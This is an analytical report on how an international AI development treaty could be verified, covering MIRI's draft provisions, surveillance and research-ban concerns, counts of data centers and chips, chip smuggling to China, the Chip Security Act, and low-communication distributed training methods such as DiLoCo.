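| Black-market monitoring | None | Some use | Strong | Strong |
| Sting operations | None | None | Strong | Strong |
| Whistleblowers | Some use | Some use | Some use | Some use |

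As clusters get smaller, inspectors can no longer find them by looking at buildings and power lines. They have to rely on purchase records, infiltration of smuggling networks and interviews with people who might know something. An inspector with a satellite image can find a site of 10,000 chips without learning anyone's name. At 16 chips, the paper relies on undercover officers who pose as chip dealers and on payments to owners who hand over their hardware, and it acknowledges that a limit this low will be challenging to enforce. Such police work need not be mass surveillance, since a sting targets a particular buyer, but it is much closer to policing the cocaine trade, Alexander's example, than to inspecting a chemical plant.

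This draft rates power-use monitoring as useful only for sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which need the kind of grid connection that serves an aluminum smelter. Officials would look for unusually large consumers and then visit them, including smelters and desalination plants. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 16 of them draw about 11 kilowatts before cooling, and the draft doesn't propose looking for loads that small in electricity data. A treaty with this design would have no use for the meter readings of ordinary homes. The draft calls electricity data generally less sensitive than other intelligence, a claim that is easier to accept for smelters than for households.

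Foreign inspectors would have fewer tools than the local police. The paper gives sting operations no role in international verification, because running them across borders would infringe sovereignty. It considers whistleblowers more valuable in international verification than in domestic enforcement, because a foreign government has few other ways to learn about a secret state project.

### Research bans and the people they cover

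MIRI's draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would weaken limits on chips. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted.

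An office of the coalition would class each restricted topic as either banned or controlled, meaning allowed but monitored. Members would have to prevent people from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing banned research. This part of the draft has no hardware threshold, so a lecturer could violate it using only a whiteboard. The authors say they are not excited about restricting research and hope to keep the ban narrow. They suggest that governments begin with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law. Still, the defenders' standard answer about counting chips does not cover a ban on teaching.

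The draft lists measures that the coalition "could" adopt to verify the ban. American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas, and the researcher's home government would be allowed to supervise. The coalition could also place auditors in high-risk organizations and monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of the same researchers.

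According to one treaty proposal, the number of people able to contribute to restricted research is small, likely thousands or tens of thousands. The contributors named in announcements and papers for six leading models add up to 2,708, and the proposal puts the technical staff of all top AI companies at around 5,000. It also cites a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. But its figures for broader groups are much larger: about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the main hardware companies, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

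The size of the monitored group depends on what the coalition's officials decide to call an adjacent area. A count based on today's companies also covers only part of the ban. The paper acknowledges that work on alternatives to current methods might take only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Those researchers need not work for any company on the list, so finding them could mean looking well beyond it.

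Tracking 5,000 specialists falls between mass surveillance and targeted inspection. The people tracked are under no individual suspicion, and unlike a factory inspection, the tracking continues outside the workplace. The critics are right about at least one serious proposal. Making the measure optional changes little, because the proposal offers few other ways to verify a research ban. A treaty could avoid this problem by not restricting research, but its limits on compute would then weaken each year.

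Whistleblower programs are a more acceptable way to involve individuals, since people come forward voluntarily. The draft covers employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and researchers. It would void any confidentiality agreement that prevented reporting, forbid retaliation against informants or their families, and offer them asylum. The proposal also suggests that leaders present the reporting of hidden compute as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. That seems harmless for a secret data center with hundreds of staff, but with a limit of 16 chips, it would also encourage people to report colleagues for hardware that fits in a back room.

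### Intelligence and challenge inspections

Each member would also use its "national technical means", an arms-control term that in this draft includes satellites, aircraft, signals intelligence and cyber operations. The others would promise not to interfere. The notes say that the article does not oblige anyone to spy, on the reasoning that states will do so anyway, which is probably true. However, the draft does not specify whose communications intelligence agencies may intercept, and only refers to generally recognized principles of international law. Nothing specific in the text rules out mass surveillance, such as searching everyone's traffic for signs of hidden training.

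The coalition's technical body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. In the stricter version from *If Anyone Builds It*, an international agency would keep information about declared runs confidential unless it found a violation. Rival governments will probably trust raw data more than an agency's summary, so sharing everything makes agreement between them easier, but it also removes the institution that could have kept developers' code and data from the two countries' intelligence services.

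Under the MIRI draft, a challenge inspection would begin with credible information about a suspected site. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could inspect people and vehicles leaving it. Each country could face at most 20 such inspections a year. Each inspection would also need a consensus of the coalition's executive council, whose first two members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own soil, leaving the other to rely on intelligence and informants. In the book's version, a majority of 15 members decides, and no member has a veto.

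The rules could also tighten quickly. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the limits on training runs, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters and the definition of restricted research. These changes would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved them. No national parliament would need to vote. A fast procedure makes sense because the technology changes quickly, but citizens who accepted a treaty on large data centers could later find it applied to smaller ones without any further say.

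### Which measures could work today

Two studies examine the methods in more technical depth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. Scher also co-wrote the MIRI draft, which relies on the study, so the study is not independent support for the draft. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews. It had not yet gone through formal peer review.

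Baker and his colleagues divide the task in two. Inspectors must confirm that declared uses of compute are what the operator says they are, and they must confirm that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. The paper describes six "layers" of verification, each of which might eventually provide evidence of compliance on its own:

- Security features built into AI chips would log traces of the work the chips do. They offer the clearest view of a chip's activity, but states would have to trust the supplier, and some existing chips might need replacing.
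- Network taps would intercept the data that passes between chips and check it against the declared work. Owners could fit some versions to existing equipment.
- Analog sensors, such as power meters, would show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.
- Whistleblower programs would encourage staff to report violations. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.
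- Interviews might expose inconsistencies, if the people involved cannot lie convincingly. The authors mention better lie detection as a possible aid and warn that governments could abuse it.
- National intelligence could help with every part of the task, and a state may be able to use it alone. Third parties would find its conclusions hard to check.

In the sensor method, inspectors estimate from power readings how many operations a site performed in a month. The operator declares its jobs, and inspectors rerun samples of them on a small cluster that both sides trust to check the declaration. If the declared jobs add up to the estimated total, the site had no operations left over for a secret run. If a declared job is serving a chatbot, the cluster would have to do this check without letting anyone read users' conversations.

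The precision this requires depends on the treaty's limit. By the formula used earlier, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month. A 10% error in the estimate is then about 10^24 FLOP, which is the entire MIRI limit. With 100,000 chips, a 1% error would be that large. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the same errors would hardly matter. Instruments good enough for a treaty that limits only the largest runs might therefore be too crude for one that halts development. Inspectors would then have more reason to require slower cables, examine the work itself more closely or have the chips switched off.

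*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that the methods based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Operators will probably still be able to circumvent the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers solve a number of open problems, some of them basic. For example, nobody yet has an adequate way to confirm from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only the job its operator declared. The MIRI paper relies on an outside estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that report on themselves securely enough for rival states, and it reports no known significant progress since that estimate appeared.

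The defenders have a problem because the instruments that would let inspectors watch machines instead of people are mostly research projects, while whistleblower programs, interviews and espionage are available now. Governments that signed a treaty in a hurry, perhaps after a disaster, would have to rely on cameras, chip counts and interviews. Fist and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification technology so that governments that distrust each other can make agreements. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, also recommends using the official AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Such work would also protect civil liberties, since enforcement would depend less on informants and intelligence agencies.

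The favorable findings also apply only to large operations. Baker and his colleagues studied operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and they recommend limiting verification to that scale to guard against abuse. Their paper gives no reason to think that the six verification layers would work for 17 chips in an office. They also recommend requiring several parties to approve the use of enforcement tools such as remote shutdown.

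### Whom each measure touches

The table sorts the measures by whom they affect first. "Warning" refers to the agreement to declare large runs, "audit" to the middle level, and "halt" to the MIRI draft. The third column lists others whom a measure could reach, either under the text as written or if officials applied it broadly. None of these designs includes monitoring users' requests, but a halt might eventually require it.

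| Touches first | Measure and design | Could also reach | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | Declaration of large runs, with usage records (warning) | Cloud customers who train large models | Secure records need development |
| Facility | Audits of models, security and governance (audit) | Company staff | Auditing is familiar; standards for AI are missing |
| Facility | Chip register, counts and cameras (halt) | Owners of small clusters | Available |
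| Facility | Review of code and training data above 10^22 FLOP (halt) | People whose data is in the training set; owners of a single AI chip | Available |
| Facility | Power and heat sensors (halt) | Few others | Research project |
| Facility | Network taps, on-chip logs and rerun jobs (halt) | Users of AI services | Research project |
| Facility | Satellite images and power-use monitoring (halt) | Other large power users; anything in the image | Available for very large sites |
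| Facility | Inspection of suspected sites (warning, halt) | Anyone leaving the site | Available if the host state agrees |
| Supply chain | Monitoring of chip factories and transfers (halt) | Few others | Feasible, with details still to settle |
| Supply chain | Sales records (halt) | Buyers of small numbers of AI chips | Available |
| Supply chain | Permits for exports of ordinary advanced chips (halt) | Buyers in non-member states | Available |
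| Supply chain | Stings and black-market monitoring (halt) | Small traders and repair shops | Available |
| Specialist | Research bans (halt) | Anyone who teaches, funds or publishes the research | Needs new law; boundaries unclear |
| Specialist | Interviews and embedded auditors (halt) | People in adjacent fields | Available; effectiveness uncertain |
| Specialist | Tracking of jobs and whereabouts (halt) | People in adjacent fields | Untested for AI |
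| Specialist | Whistleblower programs (halt) | Informants' families; people whom informants name | Available; effectiveness uncertain |
| General public | Signals and cyber intelligence (halt) | Anyone whose communications an agency collects | Available; limits left to each state |
| General public | Monitoring of users' requests to AI (in no design) | Every user of a covered service | Companies do some already; reliability unclear |

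## Counts of data centers, chips and chip makers

Inspectors need a list of data centers to visit. Published counts range from about a hundred to well over a thousand because they include different kinds of buildings. A treaty's threshold would determine which count is relevant.

A figure of "a few hundred facilities" matches the size of several public databases. Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI hardware, lists more than 500 AI clusters and supercomputers, according to its *AI data centers*. A graphic on the data site Voronoi, based on Epoch's data, shows 496 major clusters in ten countries. Their combined computing power of 79 million H100-equivalents is about four times all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, so the graphic probably includes unfinished clusters. These databases include only clusters that somebody found in public sources, so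 the actual number could be much higher.

### From hyperscale data centers to AI sites

The broadest count covers hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that cloud and internet companies run. There were 1,360 at the end of 2025, with 48% of the world's data-center capacity, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 58% of the hyperscale capacity, according to CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300 With AWS, Google, Microsoft Owning Over Half*. These figures cover data centers for every purpose, including email, video and company records. Treaty inspectors sent to all 1,360 would therefore visit many that run ordinary internet services. They would still miss AI chips in smaller buildings, since companies keep 32% of the world's data-center capacity on their own premises.

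Counting AI hardware separately is harder, and until 2025 nobody had published a comprehensive dataset. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) set out to build one in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They included any system of AI chips on a single campus that, when it began operating, had at least 1% of the computing speed of the world's leading system at the time, so the threshold rose every year. In March 2025 the leading system was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed about 2,000 similar chips to qualify.

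The researchers ran automated web searches covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day periods. A language model picked out mentions of AI supercomputers from more than 20,000 websites, two analysts searched for Chinese systems, and a staff member rechecked the most important entries. After the researchers removed duplicates, planned systems and doubtful cases, 470 systems remained for analysis.

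Measured by computing speed, 75% of this hardware was in the United States and 15% in China. Companies owned about 80% of it, up from 40% in 2019, and governments and universities owned most of the rest. These shares support the defenders' case, because two governments have jurisdiction over about 90% of the known hardware and most of the owners are businesses that already deal with regulators.

The total number of systems is much less certain, because the count of "a few hundred" includes only those that owners had let the public know about. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They found 43% of Meta's capacity, 10% of Amazon Web Services' and none of Apple's. If the missing systems were the same average size as the recorded ones, there would be between 2,350 and 4,700 in all. The true number may be lower, because the researchers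 missed nearly all of Google's own chips, which are probably in a few very large sites.

The Chinese data collected by Pilz and colleagues show how easily a count of this kind could break down. They found only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. They kept their search method for China secret because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had later gone blank or begun to serve malware. Pilz and colleagues think the national shares are sound because they agree with other estimates, but a state could clearly do a lot to stay out of such a dataset.

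### Epoch's list of the largest sites

Epoch AI now keeps a second list, of individual data centers, based on satellite images and on building and air-quality permits as well as owners' announcements. In the images, staff look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. After a newspaper reported that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they found freshly cleared land there and buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they came across two others, belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

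At the end of November 2026 the list had 99 sites, with room for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI treats buildings as one site if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, and have the same operator or hardware owner. The five largest are all in the United States:

| Site | Chip owner | Power for computing (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
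| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. If the unlisted sites were the same size on average, there would be about 215 sites in all (125 to 330 across the interval), so "a few hundred" is a reasonable estimate for large AI data centers. But the unlisted sites are probably smaller, and so more numerous. Epoch warns that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

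Even a large data center can go unnoticed in satellite images. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter. Satellite images also give only a rough idea of how many chips are inside. By Epoch's own analysis, its estimate of a site's computing power in megawatts is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Epoch's staff once mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which they knew was unrealistic for a building of that size. Inspectors can use satellite images to decide where to go, but they still have to go inside to count the chips.

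How many of these sites could host a frontier training run? Between 2019 and early 2025, the largest company-owned systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. If that ratio still holds, a site with a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity, or roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough. The 94 sites below the top five average about 120 megawatts each. At the efficiency of the leading sites, that is enough for somewhere around 100,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents. Probably a few dozen of the known sites are large enough, which is fewer than the usual phrase suggests. (Whether a developer could join several smaller campuses for one run is a separate matter, and experiments bear on it.)

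The number is rising quickly, however. In August 2024 the largest site in Epoch AI's records, a Google data center in Papillion, Nebraska, had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. No known site had reached the threshold for clusters in Biden's executive order, roughly 100,000 H100s. Colossus 1 reached it that September, and the largest site's capacity has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. In little more than two years, the number of known sites over the threshold rose from zero to dozens, although nobody had tried to hide or scatter chips. Inspectors enforcing a fixed threshold would have more buildings to visit each year, but the list might stay roughly the same length if the threshold moved with the largest site's capacity, for example at a tenth of it.

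### Ceilings on the number of clusters

The total stock of chips limits how many clusters can exist above a given size. If the world has S H100-equivalents and a cluster counts only when it has at least T of them, there can be at most S / T clusters. Calculating this limit requires a reliable estimate of chip sales, but not satellite images or honest reporting by the owners.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* makes that estimate by adding up deliveries from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, using company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. Most of the estimates have a 90% interval that spans a factor of about two. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the total at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The rest were on their way to a data center or waiting to be installed.

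The stock is now far larger. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship another 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Huawei 880,000. If Google, AMD and Amazon only kept up their pace from the last quarter of 2025, they would add almost 6 million. That would bring the total to about 50 million by the end of 2026, though the margin of error is wide.

| World stock (H100-equivalents) | Most clusters of 100,000 | Most clusters of 10,000 | Most clusters of 16 |
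|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million (running, end of 2025) | 160 | 1,600 | 1,000,000 |
| 20 million (sold, end of 2025) | 200 | 2,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 50 million (projected, end of 2026) | 500 | 5,000 | 3,125,000 |

These ceilings assume that every chip is in a cluster exactly at the threshold, so the true numbers must be lower. The five largest sites together hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, enough for 48 clusters of 100,000. Many other chips are in clusters smaller than 100,000, and Epoch's total also includes chips that have broken down or gone out of service. The number of sites above 100,000 worldwide is more likely to be around 100 than near 500.

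The MIRI draft sets the limit at 16 chips. At that threshold, the maximum possible number of clusters exceeds the actual number by even more, because a single large site holds enough chips for tens of thousands of clusters. Nobody knows how large the difference is, but ownership data narrow the range a little. If the largest cloud and internet companies keep nearly all their chips in big sites, the small clusters must use chips from everyone else's share, which was about 29% at the end of 2025. That is 5.8 million H100-equivalents, or at most 360,000 clusters of 16. Large specialist cloud companies, SpaceXAI and Chinese firms own much of that share too, so tens of thousands of small clusters seems a more natural guess than hundreds of thousands. Even 20,000 sites would be far more than the small number of very large facilities that defenders describe.

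An inspectorate could plausibly visit each of a hundred sites every month. It could visit 2,000 sites once a year with a staff like that of an ordinary national regulator. For tens of thousands of small clusters, it would rely on sales records, owners' reports and tips. Whether the claim about facilities is true therefore depends on the threshold, and defenders who cite it should say which one they mean.

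### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Total AI computing power grew several times over in the same period. A regulator could learn where most of the chips are by writing to these five companies.

Those five companies are not the ones that train most frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. The institute has also estimated how much computing power each of the leading developers used at the end of 2025, whoever owned it:

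| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to 6.1 million chips used by AI developers, a little under 40% of the chips then running. Google and Meta use many of the other chips to choose advertisements and rank posts, and cloud companies rent others to customers of all kinds. Developers also use some of their chips to answer users' questions, which took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025.

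For surveillance, this matters more than the number of buildings. If a treaty banned large training runs but allowed other work, inspectors would need assurance about the other 60% too, because a cloud customer could train a forbidden model in a building that mostly runs advertising software. Epoch estimates that a million H100-equivalents can support dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time, so a few buildings can house a very large number of tenants.

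Illegal laboratories could also rent computing power abroad, as Belrose predicted. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using compute without a know-your-customer scheme or something similar. Such a scheme examines the people who use a data center rather than its operator.

### The supply chain

Chip production involves even fewer companies. Lithography machines print the circuits on silicon, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require. Export controls keep those machines out of China. Epoch doesn't expect China to succeed in building its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

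Chip manufacturing, which uses these machines, is nearly as concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC makes approximately 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, can fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can with the process Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Three companies make almost all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A final step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory on a common base. Nvidia depends on TSMC for this step as well.

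Chip design involves more companies than any other stage, though Nvidia still dominates it. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 65.5% of the computing power counted in a comparison on Voronoi. Based on the volumes listed there, Google's share was about 22%, AMD's and Amazon's about 5% each, and Huawei's about 3%. Meta and Microsoft also design their own chips, but Epoch AI leaves those out of its totals because the volumes are small.

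China is building a separate supply chain for AI chips. Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but they are much weaker than Nvidia's and will provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Even Huawei's current output depends on foreign parts. A teardown of its best chip of 2025 found a TSMC processor and South Korean memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile of such parts to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Memory is the bottleneck, since SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, thinks SMIC has more than enough advanced capacity to make the processors, with about 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

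A treaty without China would therefore miss only a few percent of new computing power. Whether that is acceptable depends on the threshold, because Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026 would fill almost nine clusters of 100,000 or 55,000 clusters of 16. Huawei doesn't currently concentrate its chips on the American scale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is below the threshold in Biden's order even though the site draws 170 megawatts. Epoch projects that the site will have 141,000 by early 2028.

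The two supply chains are also separating. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has told investors it is "effectively foreclosed" from selling data-center hardware in China. US rules allowed Chinese customers to use Nvidia's H200 chips only inside China, while Beijing told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware for operations abroad, and for months nothing shipped. The longer this lasts, the less of China's computing power will come from chips made in factories that the United States and its allies can monitor. A chain of custody for Chinese chips would need inspectors in Chinese factories.

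Rapid growth makes a chain of custody more useful in one respect, because untracked older chips soon become a smaller share of the stock. If the projection of 50 million is about right, most of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 will come from chips made that year. If a treaty started tracking every new chip tomorrow and sales continued at the 2026 rate, chips sold before the treaty would be less than two-thirds of the stock after one year and less than half after two. The old chips would soon hardly matter for a moving limit on the very largest runs, but they would matter for a permanent limit as low as 10^24 FLOP until they wore out.

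### Smuggling as a test of chain of custody

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These restrictions are an imperfect test of whether a government can track chips after they leave the factory, and by all published estimates the United States has not been able to.

The best-known early estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled to China comes from a working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) gives their range for 2024 as 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, and the central figure usually quoted is about 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is thin. For example, Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.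 The stock that sellers claimed to have implied about 100,000 H100s, a number that CNAS (2025) calls patchy and likely unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The lower end is based on cases documented in indictments and press investigations, which alone account for nearly 300,000. This estimate is larger than the earlier one, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one counts chips in a single year and this one adds up computing power over several.

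The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. According to a New York Times figure that appears in the chip-industry newsletter *Weekly*, Chinese companies held 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The median is reasonably consistent with that figure if the figure excludes smuggled chips, as Epoch's ownership data do.

The 660,000 chips are only about 3% of all those chipmakers had sold worldwide. Some treaties could tolerate a leak of that size, and others would fail. The chips could supply 41,000 clusters of 16 or six clusters of 100,000. Each of the six would still need a large building and more than 100 megawatts of power, and satellites would have a good chance of finding it. This is the best reason to think that a treaty could be enforced against very large training runs even if some chips were unaccounted for.

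*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that in March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China. A co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer was indicted that month, apparently in the same case, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The courts may reject these accusations. If the alleged value is right, the chips were worth as much as about 5,000 sixteen-chip clusters at 2025 prices.

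Enforcing export controls has been harder in some ways than enforcing a treaty would be, and easier in others. The controls have had little help from the Chinese government, whose companies want the chips, and they don't require anyone to track each chip to its final rack. If China were a willing member of a treaty, officials both there and in the exporting country would look for missing chips, and a buyer would have nowhere legal to install them. But smugglers so far have been working for profit and have had to evade only one government's customs and licensing rules. A state that secretly wanted to break a treaty could use its own intelligence service and buy chips through a country outside the agreement.

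### The Chip Security Act

Congress has responded with a bill that would create part of a chain of custody for chips without a treaty. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for advanced chips before anyone exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the case had given the effort new urgency. The bill had not become law by mid-July. Senators were then expected to add it to the annual defense policy act, according to a news item posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

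A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would let exporters meet the requirement in several ways. They could audit or inventory the chips at the buyer's approved site. An American company that kept secure control of the chips could certify that none were missing. Or the chip could exchange signals with a trusted server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers from the server. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from northern China, but not to identify the building.

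The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says this kind of check protects privacy without enabling government surveillance. That seems fair for the signal itself, which discloses roughly where a chip is but not what it computes or for whom. Someone must also record which buyer is supposed to have each chip, but buyers of data-center hardware are nearly always companies. The same check on a chip in somebody's home would be harder to defend. As a first step toward a treaty, the bill falls short in a different way, because it covers chips going abroad but not the American sites that hold most of the world's AI computing power.

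A second bill, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, is meant to reward whistleblowers who report violations of the export controls. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026 (wtfvote.us).

### Hidden sites and chips already sold

None of these datasets would reliably reveal a secret government facility. Pilz and colleagues probably cover government systems better than corporate ones, but that is because civilian agencies and universities publish details of their supercomputers. Epoch finds sites through news reports, permits, company statements and satellite images, and a military program could avoid all but the satellite images. The program's chips might still appear in the sales figures. Epoch assigns a significant minority of the world's AI computing power to "other" owners, and nobody outside the companies can say how much of that, if any, belongs to intelligence agencies.

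Epoch's list covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, so more than half is at sites it does not include. Even on the end-2025 stock, that would be nearly 11 million H100-equivalents. Most of it is surely in ordinary commercial data centers that Epoch hasn't yet added. Inspectors with a legal right to see the owners' records could locate those quickly. That would leave a much smaller and more worrying remainder of chips that owners deny having.

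To find that remainder, they would compare what factories shipped with what owners declared. Sales data are too coarse for this today. An uncertainty of even 10% in a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents is 2 million, more than all of Colossus 2. Epoch counts many chips as delivered when they reach the chipmaker's immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data center. At the end of 2025, about 4 million H100-equivalents had been delivered in this sense but were not yet running. Fact
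ory records of serial numbers would greatly reduce the uncertainty for new chips, but records tracing hardware that has already changed hands, perhaps more than once, may not exist.

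## Experiments in training across many sites

Inspecting every large data center will catch a forbidden training run only if the run needs a large data center. Big companies already train single models in several data centers at once, and since 2024 a few smaller groups have trained language models over ordinary internet connections. Their results are relevant to two of the defenders' five premises, that large amounts of compute are concentrated in few places and that checking those places is enough.

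### Why training needs fast links

In the usual training method, data parallelism, many groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model. Each group processes a different batch of text and computes a gradient, the corrections to the weights that would improve the model's performance on that batch. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same correction to every copy, so the copies stay identical. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips have to update each other several times a second.

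A gradient contains one number for each weight, so it is as large as the model itself. The time for one exchange is roughly:

time per exchange = 2 × weights × bits per weight / connection speed

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, over home internet connections. At 32 bits per weight and a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange of data between sites would take about eight days. The model needed about 235,000 exchanges, so training it this way would take about 5,000 years.

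Data centers avoid the problem with special networks. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in one server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. Internet links carry hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousandth of the speed between servers, and add delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

Ordinary training also makes every copy of the model wait for the slowest one. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. A data-center operator can swap in a spare chip and restart from a saved checkpoint, but a network of volunteers who may switch off their machines at any moment would spend most of its time restarting.

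### How low-communication training works

The remedy is to let each site take many training steps on its own before it exchanges updates with the others. In the simplest version, local SGD (for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of correcting weights in small steps), the sites might average their weights every hundred steps, for example, which requires a hundredth of the data exchange needed to average them at every step. Between averages, the sites' copies of the model drift apart. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* that the drift gets worse when sites hold different kinds of data or do unequal amounts of work.

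In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which made the idea work well for language models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a later Google team, describes one round of it:

1. Every site starts from the same weights.
2. Each site takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights.
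4. The sites average these differences and treat the result as a gradient.
5. They use it to take one "outer" step from the starting weights, and the next round begins from there.

The outer step has momentum, so it carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. This gives a much better model than plain averaging. Epoch AI reports that sites can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

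Later versions cut the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues, so the sites don't have to send everything at once. Another method, SparseLoCo, sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounds each to two bits, and saves what it left out for later rounds. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that this makes each exchange more than 146 times smaller. Their sites also exchanged data only once every 30 steps, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent full gradients after every step.

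Google's Decoupled DiLoCo removes most of the waiting. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, as long as a minimum number have reported, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that fails catches up when it returns. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, conventional training did useful work 40% of the time, even when it could continue without the failed chips. Decoupled DiLoCo, with the chips divided into 16 independent groups, did useful work 86% of the time.

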